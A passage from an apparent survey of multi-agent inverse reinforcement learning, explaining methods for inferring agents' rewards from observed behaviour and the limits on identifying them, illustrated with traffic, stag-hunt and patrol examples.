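Yu and colleagues start from maximum entropy IRL, a single-agent method in which the probability of a sequence of actions rises exponentially with its total reward. Extending it to many agents requires a formula for their joint behaviour. The quantal response equilibrium doesn't provide one directly, because each agent's probabilities depend on everyone else's. They therefore imagine the agents taking turns. One agent at a time redraws its action, and the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the reward the agent expects from it, given the others' current actions.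 After many rounds, the frequencies of the joint actions stabilise. Yu and colleagues call the resulting distribution a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium.

The turn-taking version can differ a lot from a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each choose one of two identical roads, and both lose a minute if they choose the same one. With $\beta = 1$ and a minute worth 1, the quantal response equilibrium is for each to flip a coin, so they share a road half the time. In the turn-taking version, they share a road only 27% of the time, as if each could see the other's choice before making their own.

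This equilibrium gives a simple formula for the probability of each agent's action given the actions of the others. Yu and colleagues maximise the product of these probabilities over the demonstrations and prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, this leads to the same answer as maximising the probability of the joint behaviour.

The formula still contains a sum over all possible sequences of actions, which is far too large to compute. The method, multi-agent adversarial IRL, approximates it with two neural networks per agent. One is a policy $q_i$ that imitates the agent. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action comes from the demonstrations and not from the imitator. It has the form

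$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)},$$

where training adjusts $f_i$. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policies in a simulator and record what they do.
2. Adjust each $f_i$ so that $D_i$ is high on the demonstrations and low on the new recordings.
3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust each policy, with $\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i)$ as its reward. This equals $f_i - \log q_i$.

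For example, if $\exp(f_i)$ is 0.3 for some action and the imitator chooses it with probability 0.1, then $D_i$ is 0.75, and the imitator gains by choosing the action more often. At probability 0.3, $D_i$ is 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the imitator from the agent it imitates, but $f_i$ still contains information about the reward. In MA-GAIL, an earlier method that only imitates, the discriminator lacks this structure, so the reward cannot be recovered from it once it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Yu and colleagues also split $f_i$ into a reward estimate and a term that absorbs certain reward changes that don't affect behaviour, which reduces one source of ambiguity.

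The method was tested in three small simulated worlds with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. When three agents had to cover three landmarks together, the demonstrators scored −43.2, the method −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random behaviour −391. In a game where one agent tries to reach a target and an adversary tries to keep it away, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In the cooperative tasks, the method inferred similar rewards for the agents, although it had no information that they shared a goal.

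Mistakes can also help in theory, because they reveal how much worse an agent considers its second choice. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under linearity assumptions, a quantal response equilibrium can determine the reward function in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Traffic is not such a game, because a jam can leave every driver worse off.

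Adversarial methods need many demonstrations, and recording several agents together is expensive. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) turn each recording into eight demonstrations using four rotations and four reflections. If robots gather at a point on open ground, for example, rotating the scene by 90 degrees should rotate their movements with it. Tian and colleagues prove that the added data never increases the worst-case bound on the error in the inferred reward. In simulations with 5 to 20 agents, the added data improved both adversarial IRL and MA-GAIL. With real robots, it reduced the cumulative distance, which was the performance measure, by 13% in a gathering task and 17% in a pursuit.

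The proof covers only a single reward function shared by all agents, and the test tasks were cooperative. Streets also rarely have the required symmetry. If a junction has a highway ramp on one side, for example, a rotated recording would show traffic that could never occur there.

### Averaging over what the others might do

Drivers at a crossing usually have to act before they know what the others will do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore average over the possibilities. Let $Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the total reward agent $i$ can expect when it takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. Its average over the others' policies is

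$$\bar Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[\,Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\,\big],$$

and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \bar Q_i)$.

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing together. Getting across is worth 2, a crash is worth −4, and waiting is worth 1.5 because it delays the trip. If the other driver goes 26% of the time, going is worth $0.74 \times 2 - 0.26 \times 4 = 0.44$ on average. With $\beta = 1$, a driver choosing between these values also goes about 26% of the time, so two such drivers are in a quantal response equilibrium. An analyst works backwards, using the 26% to infer the difference in value between going and waiting, and then the rewards.

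When the others' policies are held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Haynam and colleagues can therefore adapt IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that learns $Q$ directly from demonstrations and needs no discriminator. Any $\bar Q_i$ implies an average immediate reward, which is what remains after subtracting the value of what comes next:

$$\bar r_i(s, a_i) = \bar Q_i(s, a_i) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big].$$

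Training raises this implied reward on the demonstrated actions and lowers it on the actions the current policies take in the simulator. A correction stops the reward on demonstrated actions from growing without limit. A separate step then fits a reward function that depends on all agents' actions and has the right average.

The researchers tested the method in three simulations. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, and purple gems, which are worth six times as much but only count if both agents stand on one at the same moment. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup together. In the third, four cars at an intersection speed up or slow down to get across without crashing, with the same rewards for arriving and crashing as in the example above. The average rewards were:

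| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Multi-agent inverse Q-learning | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, using all agents' actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

At the intersection, cars using the new method did as well as the demonstrators. Inferring each car's reward separately gave a negative score, which is only possible with crashes, so accounting for the other drivers matters there. In Overcooked, the new method did better than the alternatives but earned only about half as much as the demonstrators. It also trained faster, needing about 10,000 episodes at the intersection, compared with 43,000 for IQ-Learn with all agents' actions and 100,000 for adversarial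 IRL.

All the demonstrators were trained policies. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that an exponential choice rule cannot capture. One example would be a driver who never goes first at a crossing, however long the gap.

### Inference from fixed recordings

In their tests, adversarial IRL and inverse Q-learning both trained by running new policies in a simulator. For commuters, that would require a simulator in which everyone else responds realistically, and an analyst who had one would already know much of what the inference is meant to find out. *MA-UITD* presents a method that uses only a fixed set of recordings. It was designed for animal experiments, but a city with archived traffic data also has only recordings to work from.

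The method assumes that an agent's reward depends on the state it arrives in, through a list of features $\Phi$ that all agents share and a set of weights $w_i$ that each agent has for itself:

$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s') \cdot w_i .$$

For each action, the method estimates the discounted future total of each feature, averaged over what the agent expects the others to do. These totals are called successor features, written $\bar\Psi_i(s, a_i)$. The value of an action is then $\bar\Psi_i(s, a_i) \cdot w_i$, and the probability that the agent chooses it grows exponentially with this value, as before.

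Suppose a signal controller's reward depends on two features, the cars waiting at its own junction and the cars waiting downstream. Turning the light green leads to totals of 40 and 90, and keeping it red leads to 70 and 50. With weights of −1 and 0, green has a value of −40 and red −70, so the controller prefers green. With weights of −1 and −1, green has a value of −130 and red −120, so it prefers red. If it usually keeps the light red in the recordings, the weight on downstream cars must be more than three quarters the size of the weight on cars at its own junction.

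Neither the totals nor the features are known in advance, so the method learns them together with the weights by alternating between two tasks. In one, it adjusts the weights and totals until the recorded action scores higher than alternative actions. In the other, it makes the totals consistent over time, meaning that the total after an action should equal the features of the next state plus $\gamma$ times the total after the next recorded action. Because the recordings already contain the other agents' actions and the resulting states, averaging over them replaces both the simulator and a separate model of the others. The method assumes that each agent's expectations match how the others actually behaved. It can also handle continuous actions, such as steering or acceleration, which the published version of inverse Q-learning cannot.

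The researchers compared it with the two older methods in three simulated games. In Simple Spread, two agents share the task of covering two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep an agent from its target. The third was a modified version of Gems. The correlations between inferred and true rewards were:

| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, adversary | Simple Push, other agent | Gems |
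|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Multi-agent inverse Q-learning | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Offline method | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Inverse Q-learning imitated the demonstrators well without inferring their rewards accurately. In Gems, it earned 2.59 points per agent, not far behind the new method's 2.95 and the demonstrators' 3.58, although its inferred rewards were nearly unrelated to the true ones. But a planner who wants to predict the effect of a toll or a new road needs accurate rewards.

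The ranking of the older methods also depends on who runs the comparison. Adversarial IRL came last in two of Haynam and colleagues' three simulations, and in the third, Overcooked, it tied at slightly above one other method. In Simple Spread it scored −22.1, close to the demonstrators' −21.6 and well ahead of inverse Q-learning's −28.1. Each new method did best in the comparison its own authors ran, so these scores are a poor guide to how any of the methods would do on a new problem.

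Results were mixed with continuous actions. The correlation was 0.83 in Simple Spread but only 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push, and that adversary also played much worse than the demonstrator. In Gems, the imitating agents earned 3.98 and the demonstrators 3.34. The paper counts this as matching the demonstrators, but the higher earnings mean the agents behaved differently.

Researchers also tested the method on real behaviour, using pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone of an arena to get a reward. In each pair, one animal came to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred reward depended mostly on their own position, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner. The difference was statistically significant at short distances ($p = 0.026$), but there were only five pairs. To make the inference feasible, the researchers restricted the rewards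 to the positions of the two animals and the distance between them, so any other motive would have shown up as one of these. The mice's true rewards are also unknown, unlike those in the simulations.

### Large populations

None of these methods was built for thousands of commuters, since the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Mean-field games avoid this growth by replacing the other agents with their distribution. If all commuters are alike, how many others are on the main road matters to each commuter, but not which ones. The model therefore follows one representative agent and the distribution $\mu$ of the population over states. The agent's reward $r(s, a, \mu)$ and the probabilities of its next state depend on $\mu$.

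The agent's expected total reward from policy $\pi$ is $J(\mu, \pi)$ when the population has distribution $\mu$. In a mean-field equilibrium, $\pi$ is the best response to $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that results when everyone uses $\pi$. For large populations, this equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium.

In 2018, Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed the earliest method for inferring rewards in mean field games. It treats the whole population as a single decision-maker, which is valid only if all agents fully cooperate. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* describes this decision-maker's state as the distribution $\mu$, its action as a policy for everyone to follow, and its reward as the population's average reward.

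The 2022 paper explains why selfish agents don't fit this model. The single decision-maker takes into account that a different policy for everyone would also change $\mu$. A selfish agent takes $\mu$ as given, because its own choice hardly affects it. For recorded behaviour $(\mu_E, \pi_E)$, the two approaches look for a reward that maximises

$$\text{population level:}\quad J(\mu_E, \pi_E) - \max_{\mu,\,\pi}\, J(\mu, \pi),$$

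$$\text{individual level:}\quad J(\mu_E, \pi_E) - \max_{\pi}\, J(\mu_E, \pi).$$

At the population level, $\mu$ must be the distribution that $\pi$ produces. Neither difference can be above zero. The population-level difference is zero when no other joint behaviour would be better for the group, and the individual-level difference is zero when no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

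The commuters from the start show how large the error can be. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one for every 100 cars, the back street takes 20 minutes, and 1,000 of the 1,700 commuters use the main road. Suppose an analyst knows that they dislike travel time but allows for the possibility that they also like the main road, by an amount worth $c$ minutes per trip. With $x$ cars on the main road, the total cost to the group is

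$$x\left(10 + \frac{x}{100} - c\right) + 20\,(1700 - x),$$

which is lowest at $x = 500 + 50c$. An analyst who uses the population-level method assumes that the observed 1,000 cars are best for the group and so infers $c = 10$. But these commuters have no liking for the main road. The 10 minutes are the delay that one more car there causes to all the others, and the method has mistaken this delay for a taste. Under the inferred reward, the current traffic is ideal and a toll would only do harm, while in reality the best split has 500 cars on the main road.

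At the individual level, the analyst treats the observed traffic as fixed. Both routes take 20 minutes and commuters use both, so the analyst correctly infers that $c = 0$. A forecast would still have to let traffic adjust, as in the bus line example.

The paper makes an exception for games with only one equilibrium, assuming that this equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. The commuter example contradicts this, because its only equilibrium puts 1,000 cars on the main road, twice the number that is best for the group. The population-level method is therefore unsafe for selfish agents even when there is only one equilibrium.

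The individual-level method estimates $\mu_E$ by counting how often agents are in each state, computes the best response under a trial reward, and adjusts the reward until the demonstrators would gain nothing by switching to that response. To make the adjustment smooth, it replaces the exact best response with one that allows for mistakes. The researchers tested the method on five simple models with 100 agents each, including the spread of malware and firms' investment in product quality. They inferred rewards from ten rounds of play, changed how the environment responds to actions, and computed the policies that the inferred rewards would then lead to. The deviation from the correct policy was 0.41 with the individual-level method and 1.47 with the population-level method in the malware model, and 0.31 and 1.13 in the investment model. The methods were closer in the two cooperative models,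 as the theory predicts. The choice of method had a much smaller effect on the rewards agents earned. In the malware model, they earned −18.5 with the individual-level method and −19.2 with the population-level method, compared with −18.1 under the true reward.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) extends the individual-level approach to richer rewards. Many policies fit the same data, so the method chooses the most random one that reproduces the demonstrators' long-run statistics. It builds the reward from similarities between situations, which allows much more complicated preferences than the weighted sum of a few fixed features used by most earlier methods. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on their state, the error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth of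 the error from a weighted-sum reward with about as many parameters.

Discounting is awkward for a commute that repeats every day indefinitely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discounted total with the long-run average reward. Its proofs require that the population has settled into a stable distribution and that the analyst knows this distribution exactly. Rush hour is harder to fit into this framework because traffic changes from minute to minute. In the paper's two simulated examples, malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrated ones.

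A single representative agent also cannot represent commuters who want different things. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a hidden variable for the objective behind each demonstration. The method can infer different rewards from a mixed set of demonstrations without labels for their objectives, as long as the underlying tasks have a similar structure. In a city, the demonstrations might come from both commuters and delivery drivers.

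Some large populations cooperate, such as one company's fleet of vehicles. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) develops an inference method for this case, where the agents jointly pursue a social optimum. It calls the cooperative case unexplored, although the 2018 method, correctly understood, already addressed a version of it. An analyst has to know whether the agents are cooperating before choosing between the two kinds of method.

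## What can behaviour not reveal about rewards?

Choosing between the two kinds of mean-field method requires knowing whether the agents cooperate. Even unlimited, error-free recordings cannot always show this, because very different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity exists with a single agent, and games between several agents add more.

### Ambiguity with one agent

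A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any recorded behaviour. Doubling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether a minute matters more to one commuter than to another.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

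$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. No action can influence it, so the best policy stays the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999.

Suppose a commuter can drive to work over a bridge in 20 minutes or through a tunnel in 22, and cares only about time. An analyst infers a reward that includes a bonus worth 5 minutes for turning onto the bridge road and an equal penalty for driving off the bridge. The bonus and the penalty cancel, so this reward fits every recorded trip. Then the city diverts the bridge road along a 24-minute route that no longer crosses the bridge. The commuter switches to the tunnel. Under the analyst's reward, the commuter still gets the bonus for turning onto the road but never incurs the penalty, so the analyst predicts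 that the commuter will keep using that road.

### What games add

Instead of choosing one reward, an analyst can describe all the rewards that fit. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this feasible reward set for Markov games. If $\pi^*$ is the observed Nash equilibrium, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feas}} = \Big\{ (r_1,\dots,r_N) :\; V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\text{ for all } i,\, s,\, \pi_i \Big\}.$$

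Observed behaviour is consistent with every list of rewards, one per agent, under which no agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep to theirs.

Suppose each agent always takes the same action in a given state. Its feasible rewards then all have the form

$$r_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big] - A_i(s,a),$$

where $a$ lists the actions of all agents and $V_i$ can be any function of the state. The terms with $V_i$ are the shaping ambiguity again. $A_i$ is zero when everyone takes the observed action, and zero or more when only agent $i$ does something else. If any other agent departs from its observed action, $A_i$ can be any number at all.

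That last freedom is specific to games, and it is large. Four traffic signals with four options each have 256 joint actions in every state. A recording in which each signal always makes the same choice constrains a signal's reward for only 4 of them: the observed joint action and the three in which that signal alone chooses differently, leaving the other 252 rewards unconstrained.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt. Two hunters separately decide whether to hunt stag or hare. In their version, both earn 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if their choices differ. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. If an analyst only ever sees both hunt stag, the recording gives one comparison per hunter: neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. All the rewards in this table pass that test, with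 hunter 1's reward first:

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True rewards | Stag always better | Free-riding | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Under the true rewards, two hunters who distrust each other can get stuck hunting hare, which cannot happen if stag is always better. In the free-riding version, which Freihaut and Ramponi also use, each hunter is just as happy to hunt hare while the other hunts stag. In the last version, one hunter's gain is the other's loss, so the same recording could come from two partners or two pure opponents.

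These differences matter when the rules change. Suppose the owner of the forest pays a bounty of 0.1 to anyone who hunts hare. Neither hunter has a reason to abandon the joint hunt under the true rewards, because 3 is much more than 0.1, but either would do better by leaving under the free-riding rewards.

One remedy would be to keep only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi propose this definition but point out that it is impractical, since computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games. An observer also normally sees only one equilibrium.

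### What mistakes reveal

Hunters who sometimes make mistakes give away more. If a hunter in a quantal response equilibrium has precision $\beta$ and chooses stag with probability $p$, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\big(\text{average reward from stag} - \text{average reward from hare}\big),$$

where the averages run over what the other hunter might do.

Let $u$ be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $v$ the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. Suppose the analyst knows that both hunters have the same $u$ and $v$, that hunter 1 has a precision of 0.5 and that hunter 2 has a precision of 1. With the true rewards, hunter 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 89% of the time. This gives two equations,

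$$0.89\,u - 0.11\,v = 2.53, \qquad 0.78\,u - 0.22\,v = 2.09,$$

with the solution $u \approx 3$ and $v \approx 1$, as in the true game. The analyst can now reject the other versions in the table. For instance, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is −9 in the free-riding version.

Freihaut and Ramponi use this example to show that the quantal response assumption excludes the misleading rewards. But the result also depends heavily on assuming that the hunters are alike. If they may differ, only the first equation concerns hunter 1, and it has two unknowns. A hunter with $u = 2.72$ and $v = -1$, for whom stag is always better, fits it as well as the true hunter does.

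Even with identical hunters, the analyst learns only the differences $u$ and $v$. Suppose each hunter actually earned 0 when both hunt stag and −3 when hunting hare while the other hunts stag, with the remaining rewards unchanged. Then $u$ is still 3 and $v$ is still 1, so the hunters behave as before. But hunting stag together now earns them 0 in total instead of 6, while hunting hare together still earns them 2. The hunters' choices therefore cannot show which outcome is better for the two of them together, because they do not reveal how much each hunter gains or loses from the other's choice regardless of its own. Similarly, if other people's traffic noise is equal on two routes, a commuter's choice between them reveals little about how much the noise bothers that commuter.

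A game can also have more than one quantal response equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi treat the equilibrium as unique for given rewards, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis. That is true when one player's gain is the other's loss, but not for precise players in a stag hunt. If both hunters have a precision of 5, they almost always hunt stag in one equilibrium, and each does so about 1% of the time in another. An analyst could infer $u$ and $v$ correctly and still not know which equilibrium would follow a change in the rules.

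The precision is usually unknown too. Halving everyone's precision and doubling their rewards leaves the probability of every action the same, so the analyst must first fix the scale of the rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does this for two-player zero-sum Markov games. With the scale fixed, the behaviour determines both the rewards and the precision if the equations it supplies are varied enough and the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

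### When the response rule is wrong

If people don't follow the quantal response rule, the inferred rewards can be badly wrong. The commuters split 73% to 27% between routes of 20 and 22 minutes, and an analyst using the rule inferred that a minute is worth half a unit. The analyst would also predict that fewer than 1% would still use the slower route if it took 30 minutes. But the 27% may choose their route out of habit and never compare the two, in which case all of them would stay on it.

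More data of the same kind don't correct such an error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the single-agent case without assuming any particular pattern of mistakes. For each demonstrator, an analyst specifies only a limit on how far the behaviour may fall short of the optimum. The feasible set then contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and if the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward.

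Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method comes arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards while maximum entropy IRL keeps an error of a fixed size. This happens because maximum entropy methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including frequent mistakes. However, someone has to supply the limits on mistakes, and a constant reward satisfies all of them, so the analyst still needs another criterion to choose a useful reward from the set.

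### Counting equations and unknowns

If players follow the quantal response rule, their behaviour determines the rewards only when it gives enough independent equations to solve for them. Liao and colleagues consider two players with opposite interests, one with $m$ actions and the other with $n$. The payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. Comparing how often the first player chooses each of its other actions with how often it chooses action 1 gives $m-1$ equations, and the second player gives $n-1$ more. These form a linear system, $F\theta = g$. Each row of $F$ is the difference in features between two actions of one player, averaged over the other player's actions according to how often they are chosen. The matching entry of $g$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' frequencies, divided by the precision, with a minus sign for the second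 player.

The weights are unique if and only if the matrix $F$ has rank $d$, meaning that it has $d$ linearly independent rows. This is impossible if $d$ exceeds $m + n - 2$. Two players with four actions each provide 6 equations, but their payoff table has 16 entries, so an analyst who wants a unique answer can use at most 6 features to describe the table, even though more features would make the description more realistic.

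Behaviour reveals less about rewards when the players' interests are not opposed, because one player's choices give no information about the other's payoffs, and a player with $m$ actions gives only $m-1$ equations about its own weights. But if the players have opposite interests and the reward is a sum of one part for each player's action, Freihaut and Ramponi show that behaviour determines each part up to a constant. Congestion doesn't have this structure, because the delay that other drivers cause a commuter depends on whether they take the same road. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose observing the same agents in different groups, which also adds equations.

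### How much data and computation it takes

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the agents' policies exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of observations. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible set for two players with $n$ actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ if, for every payoff table in either the true or the estimated set, the other set contains a table that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry.

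For exact Nash equilibria, no number of observations is enough to determine the feasible set of rewards in every case. If a driver always takes the back street, it must be at least as good as the main road, but if the driver takes the main road on one morning in a million, the two roads must be exactly equally good. The feasible sets in these two cases are very different, yet a few years of recordings would almost certainly look the same.

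The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. The number of observations needed, with a probability $\delta$ of failure, is then of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term covers the observations needed to find out which actions the players use. For example, an observer needs about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs 1% of the time. The second term covers the observations needed to measure how often each action occurs. Halving the permitted error quadruples this term.

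Alternatively, the analyst can allow for players who miss their best reward by up to $\alpha$. For small errors, the number of observations is then of order

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The closer the players are assumed to be to an exact equilibrium, the more data the analyst needs. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than constant or logarithmic factors. These rates measure how quickly an analyst can find the boundary of the feasible set. More data doesn't shrink the set itself, which always includes a payoff table of all zeros.

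Larger groups require more samples. Freihaut and Ramponi derive a bound for Markov games in which the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of joint actions. Four signals with four options each have 256 joint actions, and ten such signals have about a million. The bound assumes that the analyst has a simulator that can start in any situation. For two players in a quantal response equilibrium, the bound contains an additional factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 10%, the factor is 10,000.

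Finding rewards that fit the players' behaviour can be hard even when that behaviour is fully known. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study games whose rewards depend on a small number of parameters. They assume the analyst has seen a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator may recommend an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. If the structure of the game is known, a computer can find rewards that fit in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the analyst also has to infer the structure, such as who affects whom, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

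Road traffic is mostly the easy version of this problem, because Kuleshov and Schrijvers cover congestion games and a city has a map of its streets. But the city may not know which residents share cars or which companies coordinate their vans, and inferring these links together with the rewards is the hard version.

### Learning by varying the rules

A planner needs to know only enough about the agents' rewards to choose a good rule. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, measure errors by this standard. In their model, which economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, possibly a random one, and a follower responds according to the quantal response rule. The leader knows its own reward but has to infer the follower's. It then chooses the policy that would be best if the inference were right. Its loss is the difference between what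 the truly best policy would earn and what the chosen policy earns.

They prove that if the leader only observes responses to one policy, this loss can stay large even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two games that look identical under the observed policy but require opposite decisions. In a traffic version, a city runs speed cameras on its main road on a random half of mornings. Drivers know how often the cameras run, but choose between the main road and a back street before finding out whether they are running that morning. The drivers split evenly between the two roads, and the city would like more of them on the main road.

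Drivers may like the calmer traffic on camera mornings, making the main road 2 units better than the back street on those mornings and 2 units worse on others. Or they may dislike the cameras, which would reverse these differences. In both cases, the average difference is zero, so half of the drivers use the main road. With $\beta = 1$, running the cameras every morning would raise that share to 88% in the first case and lower it to 12% in the second. The city cannot learn which case it is in by recording for longer under the present rule. Any policy it chooses will leave the share at least 38 percentage points below the best possible in one of the two cases.

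The city could tell the two cases apart by changing the rule slightly. If it announced cameras on 60% of mornings, about 60% of drivers would use the main road in the first case and 40% in the second. A few hundred observed choices would be enough to detect the difference.

The idea of learning from a follower's responses is older. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, showed that a follower who makes mistakes in the quantal response way is provably easier to learn about than a perfectly rational one. Bergerault and colleagues turn the idea into a method with a guarantee after a finite number of interactions. The follower's reward is again a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After a warm-up with varied policies, each round has three steps:

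1. Estimate the weights that make the responses so far most likely.
2. Choose the policy whose response would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights the most, taking the current estimate as correct.
3. Commit to that policy and observe one action by the follower.

After $K$ rounds with $d$ features, the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, as does keeping it the same with twice as many features. In the hardest games, every method has a loss of at least order $\sqrt{d/K}$, so no method can make the loss fall faster with $K$.

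The guarantee excludes the warm-up, whose length grows exponentially with the product of the follower's precision and the maximum size of its weights. A very precise follower almost never takes an inferior action, so the leader needs a long time to learn how much worse that action is.

The main experiment simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a game built from recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5 by 5 grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose probabilities for 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and a poacher then picks one of 23 targets. The poacher's reward has three features: how much of the target the patrol covers, how valuable the target is, and the product of the two. Under the true weights, full coverage lowers the value of a target to the poacher by two thirds.

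The researchers compared the active method with two simpler ones, which used either a new random patrol policy in every round or the same random policy throughout. They also compared it with three methods that learn from an equilibrium the players have already reached. They repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds. When the rangers kept their original objective, the active method was about as good as the best alternative. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers used the inferred reward for ten new objectives, such as protecting particular cells. The warm-up made hardly any difference.

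This experiment doesn't really test the impossibility result. With 23 targets, even a single patrol policy gives 22 equations for only three unknown weights, which may be why the passive methods did so well on the original objective. The simulated poachers also followed the assumed response rule exactly.

In a second simulation, which is closer to the camera example, only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's reward. It is also the best action, worth 0.88 on average compared with 0.75 for each of the others, but the leader can learn this only by using it. The active method learned this quickly. Leaders with random policies did not, and they fell further behind as the number of irrelevant actions grew.

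Before introducing a toll, a planner can predict the response under many rewards from the feasible set. If the predictions agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter for this decision. If they disagree, recording more behaviour under the present rule won't help, but a trial with a few different toll levels might. Bergerault and colleagues prove their guarantee only for games without changing states. They describe extending it to dynamic games, which would include traffic that builds up over a morning, as an open problem.

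Trials also cannot reveal a change in reward that is equal for every option, whichever policies the city tests. If cameras made every route less pleasant by the same amount, drivers would choose between the routes as before. The city can learn how to move drivers onto the main road by varying the share of mornings with cameras, but it cannot learn from their choice of route whether they would be better off without cameras.

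## Can concern for others be told apart from self-interest?

A driver who slows down to let another car in may care about the other person's trip, or may dislike driving close to other cars. Signal controller A's decision to hold back its cars was ambiguous in the same way. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that an analyst can often tell the two explanations apart by observing the same agents in different groups.

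In one model, an agent's effective reward is its intrinsic reward plus its altruism level $\lambda$ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. If all $n$ agents have an altruism level of −1, their effective rewards add up to zero, so they are purely competing. If all have a level of $n-1$, each maximises the group's total intrinsic reward.

### Two explanations for yielding

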